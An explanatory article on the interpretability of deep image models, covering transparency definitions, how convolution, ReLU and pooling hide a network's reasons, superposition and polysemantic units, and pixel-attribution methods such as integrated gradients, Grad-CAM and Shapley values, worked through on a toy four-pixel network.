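# Why deep image models such as CNNs and GANs are hard to interpret, and how they are explained

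## Deep image models and what it means to understand one

Deep image models are neural networks that classify or produce pictures. Two well-known kinds, the convolutional neural network (CNN) and the generative adversarial network (GAN), have a reputation as the least understandable models in machine learning. They have this reputation both among experts, who build or study such models, and among application specialists, such as radiologists or designers, who use a model in their own field without having built it. The usual explanation is that the model transforms its input so many times before producing an output. A photograph goes in as a grid of numbers, each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the numbers in between have no names a person would recognise.

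Anyone who has the trained network can print every intermediate number in this chain, but the numbers are hard to interpret. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) traces the difficulty to the individual steps. At each step the model applies one function out of many possible ones, and that function can turn different intermediate results into the same next result, much as 3 + 1 and 2 + 2 both give 4. Different rationales can therefore lead to the same outcome, and a user has trouble telling which of them the model has learned. In a CNN, every layer is such a step. Replaying the arithmetic for a single image shows which numbers occurred, but it does not by itself reveal the rule a layer follows across all images, or show that the rule could be put into words. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (2017) contrasts deep networks with regression,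 where a reader can compare the weights of the inputs to see which matters most. A deep network learns its own features and transforms them further, in ways most users are unlikely to be able to interpret.

Experiments are needed to determine whether people understand deep image models less well than other models. The answer also depends on what the model does and on what "understand" means.

### Classifiers, GANs and diffusion models

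A CNN classifier takes an image and returns a label. The review *Artificial Neural Network for Cybersecurity* (2021) divides the network into three kinds of layers. Convolution layers slide small grids of learned weights across the image and record how strongly each patch matches them. Pooling layers shrink the result by keeping one value for each small neighbourhood. Classification layers turn what remains into one score per category, and the highest score decides the label. The network learns its weights through training, in which a program feeds it labelled images, measures the error, and slightly adjusts every weight to reduce it, many thousands of times.

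A GAN, which makes images, consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture. The discriminator receives either a real photograph or one of the generator's pictures and estimates whether it is real. The design originated with Ian Goodfellow. *Artificial Neural Network for Cybersecurity* describes its training as a zero-sum game, in which a change that makes the generator's pictures harder to detect counts as a loss for the discriminator, and vice versa. Once training ends, developers usually discard the discriminator and use the generator alone to make a new picture from each new code.

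A diffusion model also starts from randomness, an image of pure noise. At each step, a network estimates the noise in the unfinished image and removes part of it, leaving a clean picture after some tens of steps. To train the network, developers add known amounts of noise to real images and adjust the weights until the estimates match the added noise. In text-to-image systems, the network also receives the user's prompt in numerical form at every step. A diffusion model runs its whole network at every step, whereas a GAN's generator runs once per image, so the diffusion model's chain of transformations is even longer.

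### The image generators of late 2026

It is hard to say which kind of model leads image generation today. HKU Business School's *AI Image Generation Evaluation Results Released* distinguishes text-to-image models, especially diffusion models such as DALL·E 3, from multimodal language models, which handle text and also produce images. GANs, which made the most convincing synthetic faces of the late 2010s, belong to neither group. OpenAI moved towards the multimodal design in March 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as a native part of GPT-4o, then the company's general model, and as a new approach after the DALL·E series.

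Public rankings show which image models lead, but not how they are built. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* collects blind votes between pairs of images and uses them to compute Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. In late September 2026 it listed 165 models, led by OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst with 1195 points. The highest-ranked model with open weights, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters for download, was Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, in 18th place with 1035 points. Under the usual Elo formula, OpenAI's model would be expected to win about 72 of 100 comparisons against it. On 29 November, Arena (2026), another site that ranks models by votes, also had GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst at the top of its art category, four points ahead of the newer GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst. Qwen-Image-2.1 was again the highest-ranked open model.

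Leading companies disclose little about how their image models work. When OpenAI launched Images 2.0 in the spring of 2026, it declined to specify whether the model was diffusion, autoregressive (building an image piece by piece, each piece from those before it) or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers training data, safety filters and watermarks, but not the architecture. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports that Google did not disclose Nano Banana Pro's parameter count, architecture or training methods either. These models are widely used. OpenAI says its users make about 4 billion images a week, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026).

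An outsider can send such a model prompts and look at the results, but cannot read its activations, the numbers that parts of the network output for a given input, or switch a part off to see what changes. Researchers who want to study a generator's internals therefore work on GANs and open diffusion models, often old ones. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in October 2022 and a popular choice for this work, ranked last of the 165 models on the September list. What researchers learn from it may or may not apply to the top-ranked models.

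### What counts as a decision

A classifier's decision is the label it returns. If a CNN for chest X-rays returns "pneumonia", we can ask specifically why it returned that label instead of "healthy". The designers fixed the possible labels in advance, and someone usually knows the correct one for a test image.

A generator outputs an image rather than a label. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about 3.1 million colour values, which together determine thousands of visible details, such as whether a church has a door, how many windows it has, and which side the light comes from. The output doesn't label these details, so someone who wants to know why there is a door has to choose the door as the thing to explain and find a way to measure its presence before looking for causes. A generator's decision is therefore any visible property of its image that a person singles out in this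 way. A prompt fixes a few of these properties, but "a church on a hill" leaves the season and the windows open. The model fills them in, usually with no right answer to compare against.

Much of the vocabulary of explainability was developed for models that learn from labelled data, and it needs some adapting to fit generative models such as GANs. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, deals mainly with supervised learning, where the training examples come with known answers. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) acknowledges interpretability studies of GANs but notes that generative models differ somewhat from discriminative networks, which sort inputs into classes and are the subject of most interpretability work.

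### Three levels of transparency

A transparent model is one that a person can understand as it stands, without a separate explanation. Lipton separates three levels of this, and Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions to the field, adopt the same three:

- **Simulatability** concerns the model as a whole. A person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation up to the prediction.
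- **Decomposability** concerns the parts. Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns, for Lipton, the training procedure: whether it provably converges, and whether it arrives at a unique solution.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define algorithmic transparency more broadly than Lipton does. They include the process by which the model gets from input to output, and require that it be fully open to mathematical analysis. They also hold that every simulatable model is decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton makes no such claim, and on his definitions a model can be simulatable without being algorithmically transparent. For example, anyone could work through a network with two weights by hand, even if training could as easily have produced two different weights.

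Suppose a decision tree sorts patients into high and low risk using three questions, one of which, borrowed from Lipton, is whether diastolic blood pressure is over 150. The tree is simulatable because a nurse can work through it in her head. It is decomposable because each question is a plain sentence about something she already measures. The usual training procedure tries the available questions, keeps the one that best separates the training cases, and repeats this within each branch. The procedure always stops, and with a fixed rule for ties it always builds the same tree from the same data.

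A CNN does badly on all of this. If a small CNN needs 100 million multiplications for a single image, a person doing one every second without stopping would need more than three years. Its inputs are pixels, and the brightness of one pixel is almost no evidence of whether a lung is inflamed. Its weights come without descriptions. Researchers do find units inside CNNs that respond to nameable things, but only with special methods, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues require that every part be understandable without additional tools. The error surface of a linear model has a known shape, and training can be proved to reach a unique solution. For deep networks, Lipton points out, nobody can guarantee in advance that the heuristic training procedures will work on a new problem.

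The survey's summary table also has a cross for the CNN in all three columns, but it has the same three crosses for tree ensembles, support vector machines (an older kind of classifier), multi-layer networks and recurrent networks. This is decent support for calling CNNs opaque, but not for calling them the *most* opaque. The table has no row for GANs or diffusion models.

A model's family also doesn't determine how transparent it is. Lipton argues that deep decision trees, unwieldy rule lists and linear models with very many inputs could all be less transparent than a compact neural network. A full tree twenty questions deep has more than a million end points, but each prediction uses only twenty questions. For this reason, he suggests that simulatability may come in two forms, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. *Explainability in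 Human-Agent Systems* (2019) likewise warns that some trees are hard to understand in practice, especially when they contain many attributes or test one attribute at several nodes. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) allows that a neural network with no hidden layers between input and output could count as a simple model. This fits fairly well with the usual explanation that CNNs are opaque mostly because of their intermediate transformations.

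### Explanations after the fact, and who needs them

A model that is not transparent at any level can still be given a post-hoc explanation, an account of its behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Lipton associates transparency with the question "how does the model work?" and post-hoc explanation with "what else can the model tell me?", but concedes that the boundary is not absolute. People routinely give post-hoc explanations of their own choices, even though nobody can look at their brains and see how the choices were made.

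Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count six kinds of explanation: text, visualisations, accounts of a limited region of the model's behaviour, similar examples, simpler stand-in models, and scores for the relevance of each input. They find that researchers usually explain CNNs with relevance scores or visualisations. All six kinds risk low faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Lipton raises this problem when discussing the right to explanation that European regulations proposed. He says it was an open question how anyone could prove an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing".

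How good an explanation is depends on who receives it, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include the audience in their definition of explainability. Logistic regression is simple enough to pass all three tests of transparency, but how well users understand it still depends on how its results are presented. They cite a study in which users estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when they saw the results as probabilities, and in 46% when they saw them as natural frequencies (a number of people out of a hundred).

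An expert wants to know which part of the network caused an error, whether the model will hold up on new data, and what to change in the next version. A radiologist wants to know whether to rely on this result for this patient. A designer wants to know how to remove the door from an image of a church without changing the rest of the building.

A case that Lipton retells involves both kinds of interest. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than others. This matched the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but if doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, the same patients would have received less care. A physician can spot the mistake at once if the explanation uses the word "asthma". *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* makes this a general requirement: explanations should use terms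 from the relevant field. Asthma was an input to the pneumonia model, but a CNN that reads X-rays takes only pixels as input, so anything that corresponds to a medical term has to form in its intermediate layers.

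## How the layers of a convolutional network hide its reasons

The intermediate layers of a classic CNN repeat convolution, ReLU and max pooling. Each operation is simple enough to do by hand, but each can discard information from its input.

### What each operation keeps and discards

A filter is a small grid of learned weights. A convolution measures how well a patch of the image matches the filter by multiplying the two number by number and adding up the products. The results for all positions form the filter's feature map. The filter and its map belong to one unit of the layer, also called a channel.

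The map keeps the position and strength of every match and discards whatever the filter doesn't measure. If a filter subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour, the result stays the same when every pixel gets brighter by the same amount. A whole layer can keep all the information, though, because it has many filters. VGG-16, a CNN that Simonyan and Zisserman introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), first applies 64 filters to each patch of 27 numbers (3 by 3 pixels in three colours). Its first layer puts out far more numbers than it takes in, but each output is a mixture of 27 inputs.

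A person can understand first-layer filters by looking at them, because each has the same format as a tiny colour picture. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (Shahroudnejad, 2021) shows the 96 first-layer filters of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. They are edges at various angles and pairs of opposing colours. Displaying the filters does not work from the second layer on, because those filters apply to the outputs of earlier filters, and nobody knows what these outputs look like in terms of pixels.

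ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This discards the strength of a mismatch, since −0.7 and −0.1 both become 0, but keeps the strength of a match.

Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small window of a feature map. VGG-16 uses two-by-two windows, so the next layer receives the strength of the best match in each window, but not its exact position or the other three numbers.

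Researchers can check how much of a photograph a layer preserves by recording the layer's activations, then adjusting the pixels of another image until it produces nearly the same activations. Shahroudnejad reports that in VGG-16, images reconstructed this way from the early layers are almost identical to the original. Those from deeper layers keep the general layout but lose exact colours and textures.

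### A network of four pixels

A toy network shows how this affects someone looking for the reason for an output. Its input image is a row of four pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The network applies a single filter, (1, −1), which subtracts each pixel from the one to its left, then ReLU, then max pooling over the whole row.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.8, 0 |
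| After convolution | 0.8, −0.7, 0.6 | 0, −0.8, 0.8 |
| After ReLU | 0.8, 0, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0.8 |
| After max pooling | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The output comes from the edge between the first and second pixels in image A, and from the edge between the third and fourth in image B. It is 0.8 for both images, so it doesn't show which edge produced it. It also doesn't show that image A has another edge almost as strong.

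Printing the row after ReLU shows the answer, because the 0.8 is first for image A and third for image B. The whole network simply outputs the largest drop in brightness from one pixel to the next, or zero if the brightness never drops. So a network can use all three operations and still be fully transparent.

If x1 to x4 are the pixel values, the output is the largest of 0, x1 − x2, x2 − x3 and x3 − x4. For image A, it equals x1 − x2. Brightening the first pixel by 0.05 raises the output by 0.05, while brightening the third by the same amount changes nothing. For image B, the output equals x3 − x4, so the first pixel has no effect. In each case the output is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights (1, −1, 0, 0) for image A and (0, 0, 1, −1) for image B. Such a function is called piecewise linear.

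The weights hold only within one piece. If we keep the first two pixels of image A and change the last two to 0.95 and 0.05, the drop between the last two becomes 0.9. This is larger than 0.8, so the output now depends only on the last two pixels. Attribution methods, which score the pixels of one image, often start from such local weights, so a score that is right for one image may be wrong for a slightly different one.

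### The scale of VGG-16

VGG-16 takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. It has 13 convolutional layers with five max-pooling steps among them, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. It outputs scores for 1,000 categories. Simonyan and Zisserman report 138 million parameters. The layer-by-layer table in *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016), a master's thesis, gives the exact total as 138,357,544, of which 102,764,544 are in the first fully connected layer.

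Most of the arithmetic happens in the convolutional layers, because they reuse the same small filters at every position. Processing a single image takes about 15.5 billion multiplications.

VGG-16 uses the same operations as the toy network, plus the weighted sums of the fully connected layers. Its category scores, before a last step turns them into probabilities, are therefore also piecewise linear. Near any one photograph, the score for "zebra" is a weighted sum of the image's 150,528 pixel values. The toy network applies ReLU to three numbers and has four pieces, but VGG-16 applies it to about 13.6 million numbers per image, and whether each result is zero helps determine which piece the image falls in. There are too many pieces to list, and no one has a short description that covers them all, as "the largest drop in brightness" does for the toy network.

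Simonyan and Zisserman added the layers because they made the network more accurate. Two stacked layers of 3 by 3 filters cover the same patch as one layer of 5 by 5 filters, but with two ReLU steps instead of one. When they replaced each such pair with a single 5 by 5 layer, the error rate was 7% higher. Adding three layers of 1 by 1 filters, which cannot cover a wider patch, also lowered the error, and they credit the extra ReLU steps. Much of what makes the function hard to describe also seems to make it accurate.

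### Whether the number of steps is to blame

The number of times a CNN transforms its input is not enough to make it opaque, although this is the usual explanation. A chain of a hundred purely linear layers is no harder to read than one layer, because any such chain collapses into one matrix, a table with one weight for each pair of input and output, and the reader can ignore everything in between. For example, applying the filter (1, −1) to three pixels gives x1 − x2 and x2 − x3. If a second layer adds the two results, x2 cancels and leaves x1 − x3, which the single filter (1, 0, −1) gives in one step.

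One ReLU between the two layers is enough to prevent this. The images (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) then both give 1. A weighted sum would give 2 for their sum, (1, 1, 0), but the network gives 1. No single filter can therefore replace the two layers, and the intermediate numbers now matter.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, points out that a composition of linear functions can behave in quite complex ways during training, although the finished function is linear. Depth can therefore make training harder to analyse even when the result is easy to read.

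Nonlinearity alone doesn't explain why deep networks are hard to interpret either. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) observes that a decision tree is nonlinear and still interpretable, and attributes the difficulty to deep learning's long series of nonlinear operations. But a tree is also a series of nonlinear operations, since every question in it switches sharply between two branches. The most obvious other explanation for the tree's interpretability is that a person can state what each question means.

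Similarly, Fan and colleagues cite software as an example of a complicated system that engineers understand module by module. A payroll program may run through thousands of steps, but its intermediate values have names such as "gross pay", and a programmer can check one function without reading the rest. If we replace every name with a single letter, as tools that compress web code do, the program performs the same steps but becomes very hard to read. Each variable still usually has one job, so a patient reader can work out what it stands for.

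The activations of a CNN aren't labeled with what they represent, and each one combines many values from the layer below. In VGG-16, an activation in the second layer draws on 576 numbers, and one in the deepest convolutional layers draws on 4,608. If those 4,608 numbers had labels, a person could explain the activation in terms of them. Since they don't, the explanation has to go down another layer, where the same problem returns, and so on until it reaches the pixels. The nonlinearity, the mixing and the missing labels would make even a shallow network somewhat hard to interpret. Depth multiplies that difficulty, though without these problems it would only make the explanation longer.

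### Several rationales for one result

A layer can turn different intermediate results into the same next one, so several rationales can fit one output. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* formalizes this point. It writes a model as a chain of N steps, f = f_N ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1, where ∘ means that each function takes the result of the one to its right. Training selects the function for each step from a set that is infinite in principle but finite on a computer, which has limited precision.

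The paper's example is a classifier that separates zebras from salmon. It could use anatomy, since zebras have stripes and salmon have gills, or surroundings, since zebras live in savannas and salmon in rivers. Both rules label ordinary photographs correctly every time, so nobody can tell from the labels which rule the network learned. A photograph of a zebra in a river would distinguish the two rules, but only someone who already suspected the network was using surroundings would think to try it.

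This account combines uncertainty about which intermediate result led to the output with uncertainty about which rule the network follows. Printing the activations removes the first, as it did for the four pixels, but not the second. The many-to-one property cannot be what makes CNNs especially hard to interpret, because a decision tree also sends many different patients to the same end point and stays readable. The paper adds that the set of possible functions may be very large and the intermediate results very complex, which comes closer to explaining the difficulty. It presents the problem of telling the rationales apart as open, and recommends treating any interpretation as a testable hypothesis.

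If one unit responded only to stripes, a researcher could easily test the stripes hypothesis inside the network by watching that unit or switching it off.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Many units respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these units polysemantic. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) examined ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found that channel 1660 in its second-to-last layer responds strongly to images of digital clocks and also to images of cauliflowers.

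A channel that matters for two categories may still detect only one thing, such as fur in two breeds of dog. To check for this, Hesse and colleagues measured how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to the activation. If the channel detects fur, the contributions should look alike for both breeds. They compared the two lists of contributions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. For clocks and cauliflowers it was 0.47, just below their cut-off of 0.5 for calling a channel polysemantic. A different cut-off would give a different count of such channels.

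They then split each polysemantic channel into two copies. Each copy keeps the original connections except those that mainly serve the other category. The network subtracts a third channel to correct for whatever both copies still share, so the network's overall output stays exactly the same. The first copy's activation averaged 114% of the original channel's on images of its own category and −9% on images of the other category. The second copy's averaged 125% and −21%.

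The two patterns therefore reach the channel by largely separate routes, and the channel adds them up. Someone who sees only a high activation in channel 1660 cannot tell whether the photograph contained a clock or a cauliflower, just as they could not tell which edge produced the output 0.8. The method depends on category labels and handles two concepts at a time, so it may miss mixtures that do not match the categories.

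Hesse and colleagues name two possible causes of polysemantic channels. The network may represent concepts with combinations of channels rather than single channels, or it may represent more concepts than it has channels, which is called superposition.

### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units, but its task depends on three image features: wheels, beaks and leaves. If each unit represented one feature, the layer could represent only two of the three. Training can instead give each feature a direction, meaning a fixed combination of the two units' activations.

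| Feature present at strength 1 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Beak | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| Leaf | 0.26 | −0.97 |

On a plot with one axis for each unit, wheels, leaves and beaks are three arrows 120 degrees apart. Unit 1's activation rises for both wheels and leaves, and unit 2's rises for both wheels and beaks, so both units are polysemantic.

To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's row in the table and adds the products. If the image contains only a beak, this gives 1 for the beak and −0.5 each for the wheel and the leaf. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so the reading is exact. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement to show where it fails. When all three features appear at equal strength, they cancel and both activations are zero, as they would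 be for an image with none of the features, so no method of reading the activations could tell the two images apart. When a wheel and a beak appear together, the layer reads each at half its true strength.

Training can still favour sharing, because such collisions are rare when the features are rare. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a balance between the benefit of representing one more feature and the interference it causes. Shi and colleagues work through a smaller case in which two features share one unit, one pushing it up and the other down. If each feature appears independently in 5% of images, a unit that represents only one loses the other, and the average squared error is about 0.05. If the features share the unit, errors occur only when both are present, and the average falls to 0.005.

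Sharing a unit between two features helps only if the later layer is nonlinear. A linear readout of the shared unit recovers at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the two are, and *Toy Models of Superposition* found superposition only after adding a ReLU to a linear model. The same nonlinearity also keeps the network's layers from collapsing into one.

In a wide layer the interference can be very small. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit for the total overlap between directions, where two directions of length 1 have an overlap of 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. For d features in m units, the average squared overlap is therefore at least (d − m) / (m(d − 1)). For three features in two units this is 0.25, which is exactly the value for the arrows at 120 degrees, whose overlaps are 0.5 in size. The last convolutional layers of VGG-16 have 512 channels.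 If one of them held 5,000 features, a number chosen only for illustration, the typical overlap could be as low as 0.04. The small errors still add up when many features are present at once. Computing with features that share units also takes more units than storing them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites a proof that, for a broad class of tasks, the number of units needed to compute n outputs grows at least as fast as the square root of n log n.

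Superposition makes it harder to name the features a network has learned. If features are directions in activation space, inspecting units one by one is the wrong way to find them, and researchers have to search for the directions without knowing in advance how many there are. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do this.

### How much superposition vision models contain

Polysemantic units are easy to find, but a network can have them without superposition. For example, if two units each represent one feature, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating them back restores one feature per unit. Shi and colleagues don't count this as superposition, because they require the directions to overlap. They also require that a single procedure can read every feature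 back to within a chosen error.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains that if a layer represents more features than it has units, which is called superposition, the features cannot each have their own unit. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, calls superposition a hypothesis. It warns that methods designed to undo superposition can find interpretable features even where there is none.

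Some studies of vision models claim more than this allows. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) found a neuron, in a model that processes both images and text, that responds to circles, squares, pink and red, but hardly at all to triangles or blue objects. It presents this as strong evidence of superposition. The pattern is good evidence that the neuron is polysemantic, but a rotated set of features could produce it without superposition, and pink and red are related features anyway.

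*Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) studies small networks, whose layers have few channels. It measures the interference between features on a scale from 0 to 1 and changes the activation function in the networks' narrow layers to make them rely less on interference, without removing it altogether.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) applies unit splitting beyond CNNs, to DINOv2, a vision transformer, which is a newer kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. For each unit, the method takes the image regions that activate it most strongly, computes what each unit of the previous layer contributed, and groups the regions by these contributions, without using labels. Each group gets its own subunit, and the subunits add up exactly to the original unit. The regions that activate a subunit resemble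 one another much more than those that activate a whole unit, with an average coherence score of 64.9 against 36.2, while the model's accuracy stays at 84.3%.

That is fairly strong evidence that much of the mixing happens at the unit itself, where separate signals from the layer below combine. It doesn't show whether the layer contains more features than it has units, because Bağcı and colleagues split each unit independently, and subunits of different units may represent the same concept. They also accept that their coherence measures are only proxies for human judgement.

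A different kind of mixing may occur across whole layers. In the preprint *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, independent researcher Shu (2026) sends the signal of a single deep channel backwards through the network to produce a picture. In four CNNs, these single-channel pictures still showed the whole scene, including the background. The score for a category adds some channels and subtracts others, so Shu also made one picture from each group. Both showed the animal and its surroundings. The background largely cancelled and the animal stood out only when Shu combined the two pictures.

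Shu calls this "shared-scene superposition", although it differs from superposition in the sense of storing more features than units. If the finding holds up, the reason for a label such as "cat" lies in a difference between hundreds of channels, not in any one channel. The pictures need some caution because the signal, on its way back, passes through ReLU steps that the whole photograph has set to on or off. Part of the scene may come from those settings and not from the channel. Shu supports the pictures with experiments that switch channels off and measure the effect on the predictions.

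## Explaining one classification through the pixels of the image

Attribution methods take one image and one label, score each pixel by how much it contributed to the label, and draw the scores over the image as a heatmap. Viewers can see what the image shows wherever the heatmap is bright. If the bright patch is on a bird's beak, for example, they can say that the beak contributed to the label without interpreting any of the layers between the pixels and the label.

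The methods use different definitions of "contributed". All of them can work from S(x), the score that the network gives a label for an image x before its last step turns scores into probabilities.

### Gradient heatmaps and integrated gradients

A gradient heatmap shows the derivative ∂S/∂x_i of the class score S for each pixel x_i, which is how fast the score rises as that pixel gets slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all pixels at once. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used them to draw a map for a given image and class. For a piecewise linear network such as VGG-16, the gradient is the list of the pixels' local weights. Because the gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, it can be close to zero at the pixels that provide the evidence for a label if that evidence is already overwhelming and the score has levelled off.

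Integrated gradients deals with this by computing gradients for a whole series of images. The user picks a baseline image b, usually all black, to stand for the absence of content. The program fades from the baseline to the real image in small steps, averages the gradients it finds along the way, and multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's distance from the baseline:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

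Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. The pixel scores add up to S(x) − S(b), a property called completeness, so a user can read each score as a share of that difference.

### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. For each channel k, it averages the gradient over the Z positions of the feature map A^k, which gives the channel a single weight:

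α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij

Grad-CAM computes its heatmap as ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k), the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero, and then enlarges it to the size of the photograph. In ResNet-50, an image of 224 by 224 pixels is reduced to 7 by 7 positions in the last convolutional layer, so the enlarged heatmap shows blurry patches.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each one contributed. It repeats this until it reaches the pixels. If unit i has activation a_i and a connection of weight w_ij to unit j, its relevance R_i is

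R_i = Σ_j [a_i w_ij / (Σ_h a_h w_hj + ε)] × R_j

The small number ε keeps the program from dividing by almost zero. Other versions of the rule give more weight to positive contributions, and users often apply different versions in different layers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that in ReLU networks without biases (constants a layer may add to its sums), the rule above gives every pixel a score equal to its gradient multiplied by its value.

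### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. The user covers one patch of the image with grey or black, runs the network again, and records how far the score falls:

O_i = S(x) − S(x with patch i covered)

Covering one patch of the image at a time and measuring how the class score changes at each position gives a heatmap. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used this method to find which parts of a scene matter for a CNN's classification. The heatmap depends on the size of the patch and on what fills it.

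Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are pixels. Starting from the baseline image, the program reveals the real pixels one at a time in some order and notes how much the score changes as each pixel appears. A pixel's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. If v(T) is the score when only the pixels in the set T have their real values, and n is the number of pixels, then

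φ_i = Σ_{T containing i} [(|T| − 1)! (n − |T|)! / n!] × [v(T) − v(T without i)]

*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that Shapley values are the only way to divide a result among the features that meets four conditions: the values add up to the result, absent features get zero, features with the same effect get the same value, and a feature's value cannot fall if its contributions grow. The third condition is necessary because, as *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out, a method that always reveals the features in one fixed order meets the other three and gives different values.

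The formula uses the score for every subset of pixels. Four pixels have 16 subsets, but no computer could try every subset of VGG-16's 150,528 input numbers. Programs therefore hide pixels in groups and use a sample of the subsets. Deep SHAP, a faster approximation, divides the score layer by layer, and *The many Shapley values* shows how this breaks the guarantee. Suppose a network multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1, and the baseline is 0. By symmetry, each input has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the network multiplies the first two inputs and then multiplies the result by the third, Deep SHAP gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Deep SHAP's explanation therefore depends on the order of multiplication, which doesn't change the function.

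### Four results for one toy image

For image A, with pixels 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, the four-pixel toy network outputs the largest drop in brightness, 0.8 from pixel 1 to pixel 2. The drop of 0.6 from pixel 3 to pixel 4 is a backup edge that would determine the output if the first edge were missing. With black (0) as the baseline, and also as the colour that covers a pixel, four of the methods give these scores:

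| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.35 | −0.03 |

Integrated gradients fades the image in from black, which scales every drop in brightness by the same factor. The first edge is therefore the largest at every step, so the gradient never changes and the method multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Pixel 3 gets an attribution of zero because the backup edge never becomes the largest.

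Blacking out pixel 1 removes the first edge, but the output falls only from 0.8 to 0.6, because the backup edge now determines it. Blacking out pixel 3 removes the backup edge but leaves the first edge, so the output doesn't change. Blacking out both pixels lowers the output to 0.1. Occluding one pixel at a time doesn't reveal this combined effect, and the resulting scores don't add up to 0.8.

The Shapley calculation averages pixel 3's contribution over 24 orders. In the 12 where pixel 1 appears before pixel 3, pixel 3 adds nothing. In the other 12, pixel 3 appears while the first edge is still missing and adds 0.7 on average. The average over all 24 is 0.35.

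All four rows are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient shows whether brightening pixel 3 a little would change the output, while something like the Shapley values is needed to tell whether the network could still find an edge without pixel 1. A heatmap doesn't show which of these quantities it plots, so a viewer could easily take a dark pixel 3 to mean that the network doesn't use that pixel.

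Integrated gradients also depends on the baseline. With a white baseline instead of a black one, it gives (−0.1, 0.9, 0, 0). Nearly all the credit moves from the bright side of the edge to the dark side, because pixel 1 is now close to the baseline and pixel 2 is far from it. Grad-CAM has a different problem because it multiplies the whole feature map after ReLU, (0.8, 0, 0.6), by one average weight, 1/3. The backup edge therefore appears three-quarters as bright as the edge that determined the output, even though its local gradient is zero.

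Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove in four ways that integrated gradients is the only method, within a class of attribution methods, that meets certain conditions. Shapley values have a uniqueness proof too, yet the two methods give pixel 3 different scores, 0 and 0.35. The user therefore still has to choose between the methods by deciding which proof's conditions to adopt.

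### Heatmaps of randomised networks

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a real photograph, so for years researchers judged the methods largely by whether the maps looked sensible. Adebayo and colleagues showed that this is risky when they found that heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no network or training.

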